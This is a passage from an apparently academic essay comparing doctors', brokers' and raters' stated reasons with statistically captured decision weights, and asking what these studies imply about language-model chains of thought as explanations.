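The GPs may have been reciting what they had learned about heart disease when they claimed to use most of the established risk factors, but that explains their answers about smoking less well. Smoking raises the risk of heart disease, yet 19 GPs said that they were less likely to treat smokers, and 11 had a significant weight in that direction. Some thought it a waste of money to treat a smoker's cholesterol when the smoking was the greater danger. Others wanted to withhold the drug until the patient gave up. Evans and colleagues often heard a third view, which amounted to "why help someone who is unwilling to help themselves?" These GPs were willing to report a policy that other doctors might criticise, and for many of them the report was accurate.

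Evans and colleagues suggest that the GPs knew which risk factors mattered but could not weigh so many at once. If so, teaching doctors more about risk factors could change what they say without changing what they prescribe. The paper recommends clear guidelines and tools for calculating risk.

### The same doctors on other drugs

*Judgement Analysis of Patient Management* (Harries, 1995), by one of the researchers, reports two more tasks with these GPs. After the cholesterol cases, most of them judged 130 patients who might need drugs to prevent migraine, and 12 judged 130 women who might need hormone replacement therapy (HRT). Both tasks again used 13 cues. The next table gives both indices of self-insight for the three tasks. Its last two columns show how much of the variation in a GP's decisions the stated weights and the regression each accounted for.

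| Task | GPs | Mean correlation of stated and captured weights | Variation explained by stated weights | Variation explained by regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol drugs | 33 | 0.66 | 21% | 42% |
| Migraine drugs | 34 | 0.69 | 36% | 64% |
| HRT | 12 | 0.67 | 27% | 47% |

The correlations are reasonably high, so the GPs knew something about their own policies. But their stated weights explained only about half as much of the variation as the regressions did. The regressions had an advantage because they were fitted to the same decisions, but with 130 cases and 13 cues, this can account for only part of the difference.

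False claims were common on the new tasks too. Of the 34 GPs who judged migraine patients, 30 said they were more likely to prescribe if the patient was missing work, but only nine had a significant weight for it. All 12 GPs on the HRT task said vaginal dryness made them more likely to prescribe, but it had a significant weight for only five. Harries also counted the cues that each GP had rated above 5 out of 10. On average, this count exceeded the GP's number of significant cues by 2.5 on the cholesterol task, 1.2 on the migraine task and 0.9 on the HRT task. The HRT difference could have been chance with so few doctors.

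The GPs used about four cues on average on every task, with a range from one to eight. A later study in the thesis, with 12 cues, found the same average. Doctors who took longer over each case used no more cues than the others, which suggests that the average was not simply a result of hurrying through a long list of patients.

The mismatch does not seem to arise mainly because the GPs lacked a settled policy to describe. About ten months later, Harries had most of them judge the first 30 patients from each task again. Their two rounds of judgments correlated at 0.71 for migraine but only 0.35 for cholesterol. If unsteady decisions were the main reason for the mismatch, stated and captured weights should have agreed much less on the cholesterol task, but they agreed about equally well on both.

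The GPs made similar mistakes. Harries found that the gap between stated and captured weights varied significantly from one cue to another, but no GP was significantly more prone to it than the rest. This suggests that the GPs shared a belief about what ought to matter, perhaps from their training. It also fits the argument of the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson that people explain their own behaviour with general theories of what causes what.

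If the GPs' accounts came partly from shared beliefs, the GPs should agree with each other more in what they say than in what they do. Harries tested this by calculating the decisions implied by each GP's stated weights and by their captured weights. On an index of agreement from 0 to 1, the GPs scored 0.62 for cholesterol drugs with their stated weights and 0.46 with their captured weights. The figures for HRT were 0.63 and 0.53. The expected difference did not appear for migraine, where the figures were 0.75 and 0.76.

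### Other professions and other judges

The Plymouth results are typical of a larger literature. Harries's review of earlier work lists 16 publications, with 21 data sets that can be used to compare how well judges' stated weights and a regression fit their decisions. The judges include physicians, psychologists and university students. The average share of variation that their stated weights explained ranged from 34% to 76%, and regression explained more. Stated weights tended to fit better when judges' decisions closely followed a weighted sum, as expected from the lens model equation. Harries describes self-insight in this literature as moderate, meaning that people's accounts are better than chance but well short of accurate.

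The average correlation between stated and captured weights also varied widely. The lowest, 0.20, was for students who rated how much various features of a job mattered to them before they judged any jobs. In the same study, ratings given after the task correlated at 0.44 with the captured weights. The students apparently learned something from making the judgments, so they can't have been relying on fixed opinions alone. The highest average, about 0.73, was for students judging possible roommates.

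The most consistent finding is that people's stated weights are more even than their captured weights. Captured weights usually include one or two large ones and several near zero, but people hardly ever give a cue a stated weight of zero. In a 1970 study by Summers and colleagues, students judged nations on four cues. Only 26% of them used all four, but 98% said they had. In a 1971 review that Harries cites, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein concluded that people overstate the importance of minor cues and understate that of a few major ones.

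When judges have to divide 100 points among cues, overstating the minor cues also means understating the major ones. The Plymouth GPs had no fixed total to divide. They could have rated cholesterol at 10 and family history at 1, but they still gave high ratings to cues that had little effect on their decisions. Having to divide points therefore doesn't fully explain why judges overstate minor cues.

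Rheumatologists are among the professionals with the poorest self-insight. In a 1986 study that Harries summarises, John Kirwan and his colleagues had 89 physicians assess 50 written cases of rheumatoid arthritis using ten cues, then divide 100 points among the cues to show how much each mattered. The regressions explained 73% of the variation in the physicians' judgments, while their stated weights explained 39%. Giving every cue the same weight explained 41%, and for 49 of the 89 physicians, equal weights predicted their judgments better than the weights they stated.

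Expert accounts can be much more useful than that. When physicians judged how depressed patients were and whether to prescribe, their stated weights explained 49% of the variation in their judgments, compared with 25% for equal weights and 75% for regression. When psychologists judged hyperactivity, their stated weights typically explained 63%, compared with 75% for regression. In a 1989 study of feedback by Luckett and Hirst, the mean correlation between participants' stated weights and the weights inferred from their judgments ranged from 0.76 to 0.86 across four groups.

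Some of this variety may have little to do with self-knowledge. Suppose people spread their points fairly evenly over six cues, regardless of how they actually decide. They will appear to know their policy well if they use all six about equally, and badly if they rely on only one. Harries suggests that this is why adding cues lowered self-insight in one experiment and raised it in another. It also makes comparisons between professions risky, since a profession may score well only because its members were given few irrelevant cues.

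### Two stockbrokers

*Analyzing the Expert Judge* (Slovic, 1968) reports one of the closest matches between an expert's stated and captured weights. Two young stockbrokers, each with about three years' experience, rated the 128 imaginary companies mentioned earlier on a nine-point scale, from strongly recommending against buying the stock to strongly recommending it. They did the ratings at home, spending nine or ten hours on them over three weeks. Broker A had chosen the 11 facts himself, as the fewest he could comfortably base a recommendation on, and had recruited Broker B because he selected stocks in a similar way.

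The brokers were less alike than Broker A thought, since their ratings correlated at only 0.32. But they were right about their general approaches. Broker A called himself a technical analyst, meaning that he relied on charts of prices and trading volume, and he did give the charts more weight than Broker B did. Broker B considered himself a "fundamentalist" and relied more on company accounts. When the brokers divided 100 points among the facts, Broker A's points were extremely close to his captured weights, while Broker B's were less accurate.

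How close the brokers' stated weights were to their captured weights depended on how Slovic calculated the captured weights. One method uses the change in the average rating when a fact changes from bad to good. For Broker A, a company's near-term prospects shifted the rating by 2.17 points and its price relative to earnings shifted it by 1.64, a ratio of about 1.3. The other method, like Hoffman's measure, uses squared effects, so the same two facts account for 33% and 19% of the variation, a ratio of almost 1.8. Both brokers' stated weights were far from the weights calculated by the second method.

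Slovic preferred the first method for this reason, assuming that experts should have some insight into their own weights. That may be a sensible way to choose a measure of importance, but using the result as evidence of self-insight is circular, because the measure was chosen for how well it agrees with the expert. The better argument for the first method is that people who say one fact matters twice as much as another probably mean that it moves their rating twice as far.

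The study also shows that a true claim can look false when an analysis considers each fact separately. Of the 11 facts that Broker A had called necessary, five had no significant effect on his average rating, but four of these five did affect his ratings in combination with other facts. For example, he preferred a high dividend yield when a company's profit margin was falling and a low one when the margin was rising. These effects nearly cancelled out, so a weighted sum would have given yield almost no weight, although he was right to say that he used it. Such combinations accounted for only about 7% of the variation in his ratings, so they can't explain every unsupported claim, but they are a reason to check for combinations before calling a claim false.

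Slovic showed Broker A graphs of three of these combinations and asked him to explain them. For dividend yield, he said that a high dividend makes up for poor earnings, while a company with good prospects usually puts its money into growth instead. He gave this reasonable-sounding explanation after seeing the pattern, so it isn't evidence that he knew about the pattern beforehand.

Two brokers are too few to show what stockbrokers in general know about themselves. Later work did not settle the question either. In *Analyzing the Use of Information in Investment Decision Making* (1972), Slovic, Fleissner and Bauman asked readers to treat the experiment as an illustration of the method because its sample and cases were limited.

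### People who rate AI responses

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) made a similar comparison in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, using 29,347 ratings of responses from 21 language models. The 1,396 raters were crowdworkers, not professionals, so the results are not direct evidence about expertise. They are still relevant because developers train language models on such ratings and let users describe in general terms what they want.

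The raters first scored how important several qualities of an AI model's responses were to them, such as being factual, creative or safe. Each rater then held about six conversations. Up to four models answered the opening message of each conversation, and the rater scored each answer from 1 to 100. Chen and colleagues wanted to know whether raters who called a quality important rewarded it more than other raters did.

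The result depended on how Chen and colleagues measured each quality. They first used the text of the answers, for instance counting numbers and capitalised words per 100 words to represent "factual and informative". On these measures, raters' priorities had no detectable effect on what they rewarded (the average effect was 0.08 points). Chen and colleagues then measured each quality by how other raters had perceived the model that wrote the answer. The average effect rose to 0.93 points and was clearly different from zero.

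The first result is weak evidence of poor self-insight, because someone can value factual answers without caring how many capitalised words they contain. The second depends less on particular wording, but it averages many people's opinions of a model, so it reveals little about any single answer. The Plymouth study largely avoids this problem, because the GPs rated the same labelled facts they had seen on screen.

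Length was more strongly associated with the ratings than any other feature Chen and colleagues measured. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher, other measured features being equal. The survey had not asked about length, so raters could not include it in their stated priorities. Some mentioned it in their comments, though, and those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. Raters' rankings of abstract qualities did not predict this difference.

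The raters also gave reasons for each choice, which makes this one of the few studies with accounts of individual decisions. After a conversation, they scored how well their preferred answer had done on each quality and how much that quality had mattered in choosing it. The two scores were closely related, but the reasons had almost no relation to the measured features of the text. Raters may have known which perceptions had guided them. But they gave both scores at the same time, after choosing, so they may simply have cited whatever they liked about the answer as their reason for choosing it.

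Chen and colleagues could not measure the self-insight of individual raters because six conversations were too few. When they estimated a person's weights from each half of the conversations, the two estimates were almost unrelated. They compared groups of people, which is a looser test than comparing one doctor's stated weights with that doctor's own decisions.

### False claims and omissions

In studies of experts, the most common error is claiming to use a cue that did not affect the decision. Evans and colleagues found this error for most of the cues on their list, and earlier studies also found that people reported using more cues than they did. Some of the claimed cues may have had small effects or mattered only in combination with others, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap between ten claimed cues and four significant ones.

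Professionals also understate the cues that matter most. On the migraine task, the mean captured weight was 0.67 for the frequency of attacks and 0.10 for their duration. The GPs gave frequency a mean rating of 9.2 and duration 6.8. They knew that frequency mattered more, but their ratings didn't show that it mattered nearly seven times as much. An explanation like this can include every cue and still be badly misleading about what drove the decisions.

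Outright omissions seem to be rarer, though Harries's tables contain a few. Four of the 34 GPs were significantly more likely to prescribe migraine drugs to men than to women with the same symptoms. Only one GP had reported favouring men and one favouring women, so at least two of these four must have said that the patient's sex made no difference. The evidence is slight, because chance would produce about one significant result in favour of men among 34 doctors. But patients would want to know if their sex influenced what they were prescribed.

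The way researchers ask their questions also affects which errors they find. Evans and colleagues asked GPs about every cue in turn, so a GP could omit an influence only by denying it, but could falsely claim one just by agreeing that a medically relevant fact had mattered. A person writing a letter or a model producing a chain of thought isn't given a list of cues, and can omit one by not mentioning it.

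## How much of the mismatch comes from the measurement?

The Plymouth GPs named about ten cues as influences on their prescribing, but only about four had significant weights in their decisions. Both numbers depend on the method of measurement. The researchers estimated the weights from a limited number of somewhat erratic judgments and compared them with ratings that each doctor gave once, on a scale the researchers had chosen. Errors in either measurement can make doctors look less self-aware than they are.

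### Too few cases

A regression weight is significant if it is too far from zero for chance to be a likely explanation. How far that is depends on the number of cases. When the cues are nearly independent, the standard error of a standardised weight (the typical size of its estimation error) is about

√((1 − R²) / (n − k − 1))

where n is the number of cases, k is the number of cues and R² is the share of variation that the model explains. With 130 cases, 13 cues and half the variation explained, this is √(0.5 / 116), or 0.066. A weight has to be about 1.98 standard errors from zero to count as significant, so anything below 0.13 fails the test.

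A doctor who gives a cue a weight of 0.10 will usually seem to ignore it, because the regression has only about a one in three chance of detecting it. On the cholesterol task, the mean weight for family history was 0.06, and 7 of the 33 GPs had a significant weight for it. Researchers would need around 1,100 cases to have an 80% chance of a significant result for a true weight of 0.06. If every GP had given family history that weight, we would expect about four significant results. The low count is therefore compatible with most of the GPs being right that family history influenced them somewhat.

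Beckstead (2007), in *A note on determining the number of cues used in judgment analysis*, criticises researchers for assuming that a cue was not used if its effect was not statistically significant. One of his examples is a study of seven livestock judges who rated the breeding quality of pigs. When they judged 128 written cases, they appeared to use 10.1 of the 11 cues on average. When they judged photographs of eight pigs, twice each, they appeared to use 0.9. The original researchers thought this was because the characteristics of real pigs are correlated. Beckstead recalculated the effect sizes and found that many cues were more strongly related to the judgments of the photographs than to those of the written cases, but there were too few photographs for the effects to reach significance.

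The number of cues an expert appears to use also depends on how strict the significance test is. In a study of 26 psychiatrists deciding whether to prescribe a drug on the basis of eight symptoms, an average of 2.4 symptoms per psychiatrist had significant weights at the usual 5% level and 1.0 at the 0.1% level. Neither figure is the number of symptoms that influenced a psychiatrist. Comparing the sizes of the stated and captured weights is safer than counting how many are significant.

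### Noise in both sets of weights

Comparing sizes has its own difficulty, because random error in either set of weights pulls the correlation between them towards zero. Statisticians call this attenuation, and a simple formula describes it:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of stated weights × reliability of captured weights)

Reliability is the expected correlation between two measurements of the same thing under the same conditions. Suppose the true correlation between a judge's stated and captured weights is 0.80, but their reliabilities are 0.70 and 0.80. The observed correlation will be about 0.80 × √(0.70 × 0.80), or 0.60. A researcher who overlooks this will think the judge's self-insight is much worse than it is.

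Stated weights are especially prone to this kind of error. Harries, Evans and Dennis (2000), in *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, point out that a judge gives them only once, while captured weights are estimated from every judgment in the study.

A rough correction for measurement error is possible for the cholesterol task. By the standard error formula, about a sixth of the variation among a typical GP's 13 captured weights was estimation error, which implies a reliability of about 0.83. If the GPs' ratings contained no random error, the average correlation of 0.66 between stated and captured weights would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.72. If the ratings had a reliability of 0.80, which is only a guess, the true correlation would be about 0.81.

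A larger correction would be hard to justify. Harries estimated the weights of 30 of these GPs again about ten months later, and each GP's two sets of weights correlated at 0.58 on average. That is low, but some of the GPs may have changed their policies in the meantime. Such changes can't explain errors in the GPs' descriptions, because they had been asked to describe decisions they had just made.

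Regressions predict doctors' decisions better than the doctors' stated weights do. Inconsistent judging can't explain the difference, because it limits how well either can predict. Regressions have an advantage on the cases used to fit them, but that can't be the whole reason, because Harries cites several studies in which both models had to predict new judgments and the stated weights still did worse.

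### Scales that flatten the answers

People's ratings may be too even because of how they use rating scales. A GP might feel that 1 out of 10 is too dismissive for any recognised risk factor, and start at 5. If the GP compressed all the ratings proportionally into the range from 5 to 10, the minor cues would look overrated, but the correlation between stated and captured weights would not change.

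Ratings may also compress differences unevenly. Suppose GPs' ratings were proportional to the square roots of their weights, which would shrink the relative differences. The mean weights for cholesterol, diabetes and family history were 0.38, 0.15 and 0.06, so if cholesterol were rated 9, diabetes would be rated 5.7 and family history 3.6. The GPs' median ratings were 9, 7 and 7. Even this fairly strong distortion would explain only part of the overrating of family history.

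Consistent squeezing can't explain why some cues that GPs rated at 8 or 9 had large captured weights and others had almost none. Estimation error would scatter the weights somewhat, but a standard error of 0.07 is small compared with the difference between a weight of 0.4 and one near zero.

### Correlated cues

Making the cues independent may penalise a doctor with a sensible habit. Suppose a doctor treats body weight and blood pressure as interchangeable, and relies on one for some patients and the other for the rest. This makes little difference with real patients, who often have both problems or neither. In cases with independent cues, each cue affects the decision only when the doctor is relying on it. If a cue shifts the likelihood of prescribing by 20 points when the doctor relies on it, and the doctor relies on each half the time, the regression will give each cue an average effect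 of only 10 points. The doctor may rate both as very important and appear to have overrated them.

Harries rejects this as a full explanation because the mismatch also appears in studies with correlated cues. The rheumatologists whose stated weights did worse than equal weights judged cases with correlated cues. Stated weights did much better among the physicians who judged depression, whose cases had independent cues.

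There is some evidence that independent cues make self-insight look worse. Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, had students judge possible roommates. The students' stated and captured weights agreed better when the cues were correlated as they are in real life. However, the weights of correlated cues are hard to estimate separately, so Reilly and Doherty grouped the cues into five factors and compared the totals. Harries suspects that the grouping raised the agreement, since overrating one cue in a group can offset underrating another.

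### Policies that are not weighted sums

A cue can also look overrated because it matters only in combination with others, as dividend yield did for one of Slovic's stockbrokers. Harries tested this with 36 other GPs, in Cornwall. The GPs judged the same 100 patients twice, first rating how likely they would be to prescribe a cholesterol drug and then rating the patient's risk of heart disease. After each task, Harries asked them to rate the cues and describe any that had mattered in combination. One GP would not prescribe to patients who opposed treatment, and others said they would be very unlikely to prescribe at some cholesterol levels, whatever the other cues.

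Harries then added several such patterns to the regressions. At least one improved the model for 21 of the 36 GPs on the prescribing task and 19 on the risk task. If unmodelled combinations were causing the mismatch, these GPs should have appeared to have less self-insight than the others, but the difference was not significant on either task. One GP had described refusing patients who opposed treatment. A model in which the patient's attitude changed the effect of every other cue did not improve the fit for that GP, although it did for five others.

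One result went against the explanation. Some GPs treated well controlled and poorly controlled diabetes differently from what a straight line would predict, and these GPs were less likely than the others to overrate diabetes on the risk task. Harries considers this enough to reject the explanation. That seems too strong, because it was the only significant result among eight similar comparisons, and only just significant. The lack of a difference in self-insight is also weak evidence with just 36 doctors. Harries found no support for the explanation but did not rule it out, and concedes that the GPs may have used combinations that nobody tested.

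The risk task also tested whether the GPs had misunderstood the question. A GP who gave family history a 7 might have meant that it is medically serious, not that it had influenced the decision. When a doctor is judging risk, the two meanings are nearly the same, so overrating caused by this misunderstanding should disappear, but the GPs still overrated cues.

All these GPs had to describe their policies by rating one cue at a time, which may not suit people who think differently. *Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) describes a study in which researchers interviewed 19 flight instructors about how they made their judgments. For 12 of them, the policy they described predicted their judgments better than regression weights did. This is one of the best results for experts' own accounts, and it suggests that experts can rate cues poorly and still know how they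 make their judgments.

### A judge with a known policy

Nobody knows a doctor's true policy, so it is hard to tell how much these artefacts matter. In a commentary published with Newell and Shanks's review, the psychologist Tim Rakow reports testing the usual analysis on a policy he did know, a statistical formula that used seven cues to predict the probability that a university would offer an applicant a place. He fitted a linear regression to the formula's predictions, as he had done with people's judgments, and only five of the seven cues had significant weights.

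A complete and accurate list of the formula's cues would therefore have seemed to contain two false claims. An expert might list unused cues by mistake or to look thorough, but neither explanation applies to a formula, so the error must have come from the analysis. One likely source is that the formula came from logistic regression, which bends the line at both ends to keep probabilities between 0 and 1. A straight-line model treats that bending as noise.

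If a perfect account can get an imperfect score, as in Rakow's example, researchers need to know what a perfect account would score before they interpret anyone else's. The example doesn't show how much self-insight people have. On the cholesterol task, the reliability estimated above suggests that a GP who stated his weights perfectly would have an expected correlation of about √0.83, or 0.91, with his captured weights. The GPs' average of 0.66 is well below that, but the shortfall is smaller than it would be against a benchmark of 1.

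Researchers can estimate this ceiling by simulation. They choose a set of weights and use it to generate judgments of the same cases, with as much inconsistency as real judges show. They then run the analysis with the true weights as the stated ones, so any shortfall from perfect agreement is due to the method. They can do the same with language models in which a known policy has been planted. Without such a check, a low score might reflect the judge's ignorance of their own weights, the researchers' model or both.

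In Rakow's description of self-insight research, the researchers and the judge both try to recover the judge's policy, the researchers from the decisions and the judge from memory. It is unfair to blame the judge for every disagreement, particularly if the researchers have considered only policies that are weighted sums of the cues. In another study, Rakow and his colleagues asked mental health practitioners which of several descriptions fitted how they judged cases. Many chose descriptions in which what they looked for next depended on what they had just learned, or in which other cues could not outweigh a strong one. If these practitioners were asked to divide points among cues to show how much each mattered, they would have to misdescribe how they judge.

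### Recognising one's own policy

People may know their policies but be unable to put them into numbers. To test this, Reilly and Doherty showed students a set of captured policies and asked them to pick out their own. In their 1989 study, seven of 11 students succeeded, and Reilly and Doherty wrote of an "astonishing degree of insight". In their 1992 study, 35 of 77 succeeded. Both results were far better than guessing, although the usual comparison of weights showed only poor to moderate self-insight in the same students.

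Harries, Evans and Dennis gave a similar test to 32 of the Plymouth GPs, about ten months after they had judged the patients. Each GP saw bar charts of 12 captured policies, including their own, and picked the three most likely to be theirs. They then did the same with charts of stated policies. Guessing would include the right chart a quarter of the time. On the cholesterol task, 17 of 30 GPs included their captured policy and 18 of 30 included their stated one. On the migraine task, where the GPs' policies were more alike, 12 of 30 included the right chart for each kind of policy.

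These results show that the GPs knew something about their policies, but they don't show that the GPs knew more than their ratings had revealed. A GP can pick out the right chart by remembering one or two unusual features of their policy, such as being less willing to treat smokers, without knowing how much anything else mattered. On the cholesterol task, the GPs who recognised their captured policies had stated them only slightly better than the others (average correlations of 0.68 and 0.63), and the difference was not significant.

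The GPs may also have picked the charts that looked most like good medical practice. Those who recognised their stated policies tended to be the ones whose policies resembled the others on display. Harries suggests that a GP who had given the accepted answer ten months earlier could find the right chart by choosing the accepted answer again, without remembering anything.

Beckstead raises another problem with how researchers displayed the policies. Reilly and Doherty showed cues without a significant weight as zeros, and most of their students said they had used the pattern of zeros to find their own policy. The GPs' charts had darker bars for significant cues. Since only about four of the 13 bars were dark, the pattern may have been easier to recognise than the weights. A different significance level would have changed the pattern, and perhaps how many people recognised it.

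### What the doctors looked at

A second study in the same paper suggests what the GPs' ratings may have reflected. Thirty GPs judged 100 of the cholesterol cases again, with the facts about each patient hidden. The GPs uncovered facts one at a time, in any order, and could decide at any point. Most GPs uncovered between three and ten facts per patient on average, and the median was 6.4. Only about four facts had a significant weight.

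Harries compared how often each GP had looked at each cue with the GP's ratings, given ten months earlier, of what had influenced their decisions. This analysis left out ten GPs whose policies seemed to have changed and one whose decisions the regression could hardly predict. For the other 19, the ratings correlated more strongly with how often the GPs looked at each cue (0.65) than with the captured weights from the new task (0.46), which measure how much each cue affected their decisions.

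Comparing the ratings with the new weights is somewhat unfair to the GPs, who had been describing their earlier decisions. When Harries compared the ratings with the captured weights from those decisions, the correlation rose to 0.55. In the new task, how often the GPs looked at each cue correlated at 0.59 with the captured weights, which was not significantly different from 0.55. Someone who had only a record of what a GP looked at could therefore have estimated the weights about as well as the GP did.

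People may remember what they paid attention to but not how much it affected their decisions. A GP who checks every patient's family history would remember doing so, even if the history rarely changed the decision. Or the GPs may have had a shared idea of what matters in heart disease, which guided both what they looked at and how they rated it. Harries found support for both explanations, and this study can't separate them.

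Some of the claims that appear false may be inaccurate about what influenced the experts' decisions but fairly accurate about what they paid attention to. An expert can truthfully say "I considered her family history" even if it didn't affect the decision.

### What would count as a fair test?

Newell and Shanks take the argument about measurement much further. They review several areas of research on decision making and find little convincing evidence of unconscious influences. They argue that researchers often conclude that people are unaware of an influence after asking about it badly, and they propose four criteria for a fair test. The table applies these criteria to the Plymouth GPs' ratings.

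| Criterion | What it requires | The Plymouth GPs' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Factors that don't affect the decisions, such as a wish to look good, should not affect the answers | Each GP gave one rating per cue, to a researcher |
| Relevance | The questions should cover only information that bears on the decision | The questions covered every cue, but assumed that each had its own separate effect |
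| Immediacy | Researchers should ask during the task or as soon as possible afterwards | The GPs answered right after the last of about 130 patients |
| Sensitivity | People should have the best conditions for recall, such as seeing the same cues again | The GPs had a list of the cues, but no patients in front of them |

Newell and Shanks say that one-off ratings after a long series of judgments fail on reliability, immediacy and sensitivity. That seems a harsh description of the Plymouth study, which did better than many on immediacy and sensitivity. But at the end of the session each GP had to summarise about 130 decisions from memory, and may have given too much weight to a few striking patients.

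The relevance criterion is the hardest to apply. Newell and Shanks imagine someone who orders spinach because they believe it is healthy, but has long forgotten learning this from their mother. The person gives the right reason for the order, so asking about the mother would be a poor test of whether they know why they chose spinach.

People can report more accurately what they relied on when researchers ask right after each judgment. In a 2006 study by Lagnado and colleagues, people learned to make predictions from several cues and, after every prediction, rated how much they had relied on each cue. Their ratings correlated strongly with the cue weights that the researchers estimated from short runs of consecutive predictions. These were novices learning a laboratory task, so the result may not apply to experts with habits formed over decades.

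McLaren, Dunn and colleagues reply in *Why decision making may not require awareness* that frequent questions may change what they are meant to measure, because people who have to report on every decision may start to decide more deliberately. Lagnado and colleagues had found that the questions did not affect accuracy, but people can reach the same accuracy by different strategies. McLaren and colleagues also describe experiments in which people learned to sort green squares that differed slightly in brightness or hue. People who could say which property mattered responded differently to new squares from people who couldn't. The second group's responses resembled those of pigeons in similar experiments. This suggests that failing to report a cue can reflect a real difference in how someone decides, and not just a badly worded question.

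The philosophers Ryan Ogilvie and Peter Carruthers object to the evidence from policy recognition because a doctor may recognise a policy afterwards only because the chart seems familiar, without having followed it consciously. The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Piotr Winkielman add that researchers can't tell which questions are relevant until they know what caused the decision, which is often what they are trying to find out. They also point out that researchers hoping to find unconscious influences have an incentive to use weak tests of awareness.

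In their reply, *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making*, Shanks and Newell agree about the incentive and welcome Rakow's idea of two attempts at recovery. They accept that people may construct their knowledge after a decision, and that even an immediate report may not describe what caused the decision. They still maintain that what people can report is much more closely tied to how they decide than many psychologists have assumed, though they allow that the two could differ.

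Much of this dispute is about consciousness. Whichever side is right, the weight a doctor says he gives a factor can be accurate or inaccurate. He might infer his policy from watching what he prescribes, as a colleague could, and still describe it correctly.

### What survives

The best evidence for a real mismatch comes from averages over many doctors, because random errors in their weights largely cancel out. Harries gives the captured weights of 30 GPs for the last 100 cholesterol cases. They averaged 0.41 for cholesterol and 0.05 for family history, with a standard error of about 0.02 for family history. Even if the true mean for family history was as high as 0.09, it was less than a quarter of the figure for cholesterol, yet the GPs' median ratings were 7 and 9. Neither a shortage of cases nor inconsistent judging can explain an exaggeration of this size. The way GPs used the rating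 scale and combinations of cues that the regressions missed may explain some of it, but Harries's tests give little reason to think that they explain it all.

The evidence about any one doctor is much weaker. Suppose a GP rates the importance of family history as 7 and has a captured weight of 0.06 for it. With 130 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.08 to 0.20. The true weight could be zero, making the GP's claim false, or half the average weight for cholesterol, making the claim only a moderate exaggeration.

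## Is a chain of thought more like an explanation afterwards or like thinking aloud?

The Plymouth GPs rated the cues after their last patient, so their ratings could not have affected the decisions they described. A language model writes its chain of thought before its answer, and that text is part of its input when it produces the answer. Psychologists also ask people to think aloud while they work, which seems closer to what the model does than filling in a questionnaire afterwards. They have long argued over how far to trust what people say when thinking aloud.

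### Reporting thoughts and explaining them

The dominant theory of such reports comes from *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980). According to this theory, people can report only what is in short-term memory or what they can still retrieve from long-term memory. Short-term memory holds only a few items at once, perhaps four. A woman who multiplies 17 by 45 in her head will at some point be holding 315, the product of 7 and 45, and can say "315" as she goes. If she adds 3 and 4, she recalls 7 without any intermediate step passing through her short-term memory, so she has nothing more to report.

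People who think aloud say what they are already attending to. Ericsson and Simon expected this to slow people down slightly, especially if they had to turn images into words, but not to change the course of their thinking. Ericsson and Simon were much more wary of asking people to explain themselves. To give a reason, people often have to look for connections they hadn't considered, which changes what they attend to. If they never attended to the information the researcher wants, they can only infer an answer.

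Delay makes people's accounts of their thinking less accurate. Just after a short task, they still remember some of their thoughts. After a long series of similar cases, they confuse one case with another, and the steps they repeat most often become automatic, so they don't remember them. If a researcher then asks how they did the task in general, they may piece together an answer from the few cases they remember, or rely on what they know about how it should be done.

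The Plymouth GPs rated the cues after they had made their decisions, so their false claims are weak evidence about what they would have said while deciding.

The wording of a question matters too. Ericsson and Simon imagine asking someone who has solved a problem whether she used a particular subgoal. She can easily say yes without remembering anything. Her report is better evidence if she names the subgoal in answer to an open question, and better still if she mentions it unprompted while working. A model writing a chain of thought also mentions its steps unprompted while working, which is an advantage over the GPs' ratings.

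### Does thinking aloud change the thinking?

*The validity of verbal protocols* (Russo, Johnson and Stephens, 1989) tested the theory on 24 students. The students solved anagrams, chose between gambles, completed visual patterns and added three-digit numbers in their heads. Each student did one of these tasks silently, one while thinking aloud, and two while reporting their thoughts after each problem. According to the theory, thinking aloud should not affect accuracy on the anagrams or the gambles, but it might affect the sums, which strain short-term memory, and the patterns, which people have to translate into words.

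Thinking aloud lowered accuracy on the sums by 14 percentage points, as the theory allowed, but raised it on the gambles by 20 points. It had no significant effect on accuracy in the other two tasks. Students also took 22% longer over the gambles and 44% longer over the anagrams when thinking aloud.

The gambles show how speaking might improve performance. In one, students chose between a 32% chance of winning $6.90 and a 54% chance of winning $4.30. The right choice has the higher average payoff, and finding it means working out that 0.32 × 6.90 is about 2.21 and 0.54 × 4.30 is about 2.32. The arithmetic is tedious, and Russo and colleagues suggest that students may have taken fewer shortcuts when someone was listening. If so, a transcript of careful multiplication would accurately record what a student did aloud but would be a poor guide to what the same student does in silence.

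The reports students gave afterwards had more serious problems. When students had only their answer in front of them, they made 25% to 74% fewer statements, depending on the task, than when they thought aloud. When they could see the problem again, they made more statements about the sums than they had while thinking aloud (13.3 per problem, up from 10.1), probably because they were working out the answer again. These comparisons treat the think-aloud transcripts as the standard, though those may also have been incomplete. Knowing they would have to report also changed how accurately students solved some of the problems, even though they worked in silence.

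Other studies have produced results more favourable to thinking aloud. *Methodological issues in judgment and decision‐making research* describes an experiment in which a computer recorded what information people looked up. Thinking aloud slowed them down but did not change how much they looked up, the pattern of their search, or the accuracy of their judgments. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) found that people reported more while deciding than afterwards, and that the reports they gave while deciding revealed more about the steps of the decision.

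Russo and colleagues still wrote that verbal reports offered more insight into how people process information than anything else did. But because the theory had failed to predict which tasks thinking aloud would change, they recommended always comparing people thinking aloud with a group working in silence. The equivalent for a language model is to have it answer the same questions with and without a chain of thought.

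### Process tracing and regression

Thinking aloud is one form of process tracing, or following a decision as someone makes it. Other forms include tracking eye movements and Harries's method of hiding the facts about a patient and recording which ones a GP uncovers. In 1979 the psychologists Hillel Einhorn, Don Kleinmuntz and Benjamin Kleinmuntz compared process tracing with regression and argued that the two describe the same judgments at different levels of detail.

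Suppose a loan officer approves everyone with low debts without opening their repayment record. If an applicant's debts are high, he opens the record and approves the loan only if it is clean. Half the applicants have high debts and, independently, half have a bad record. A regression on his decisions gives debts and the repayment record equal weight. Its predictions correlate with his decisions at 0.82, and with a suitable cut-off they match every decision.

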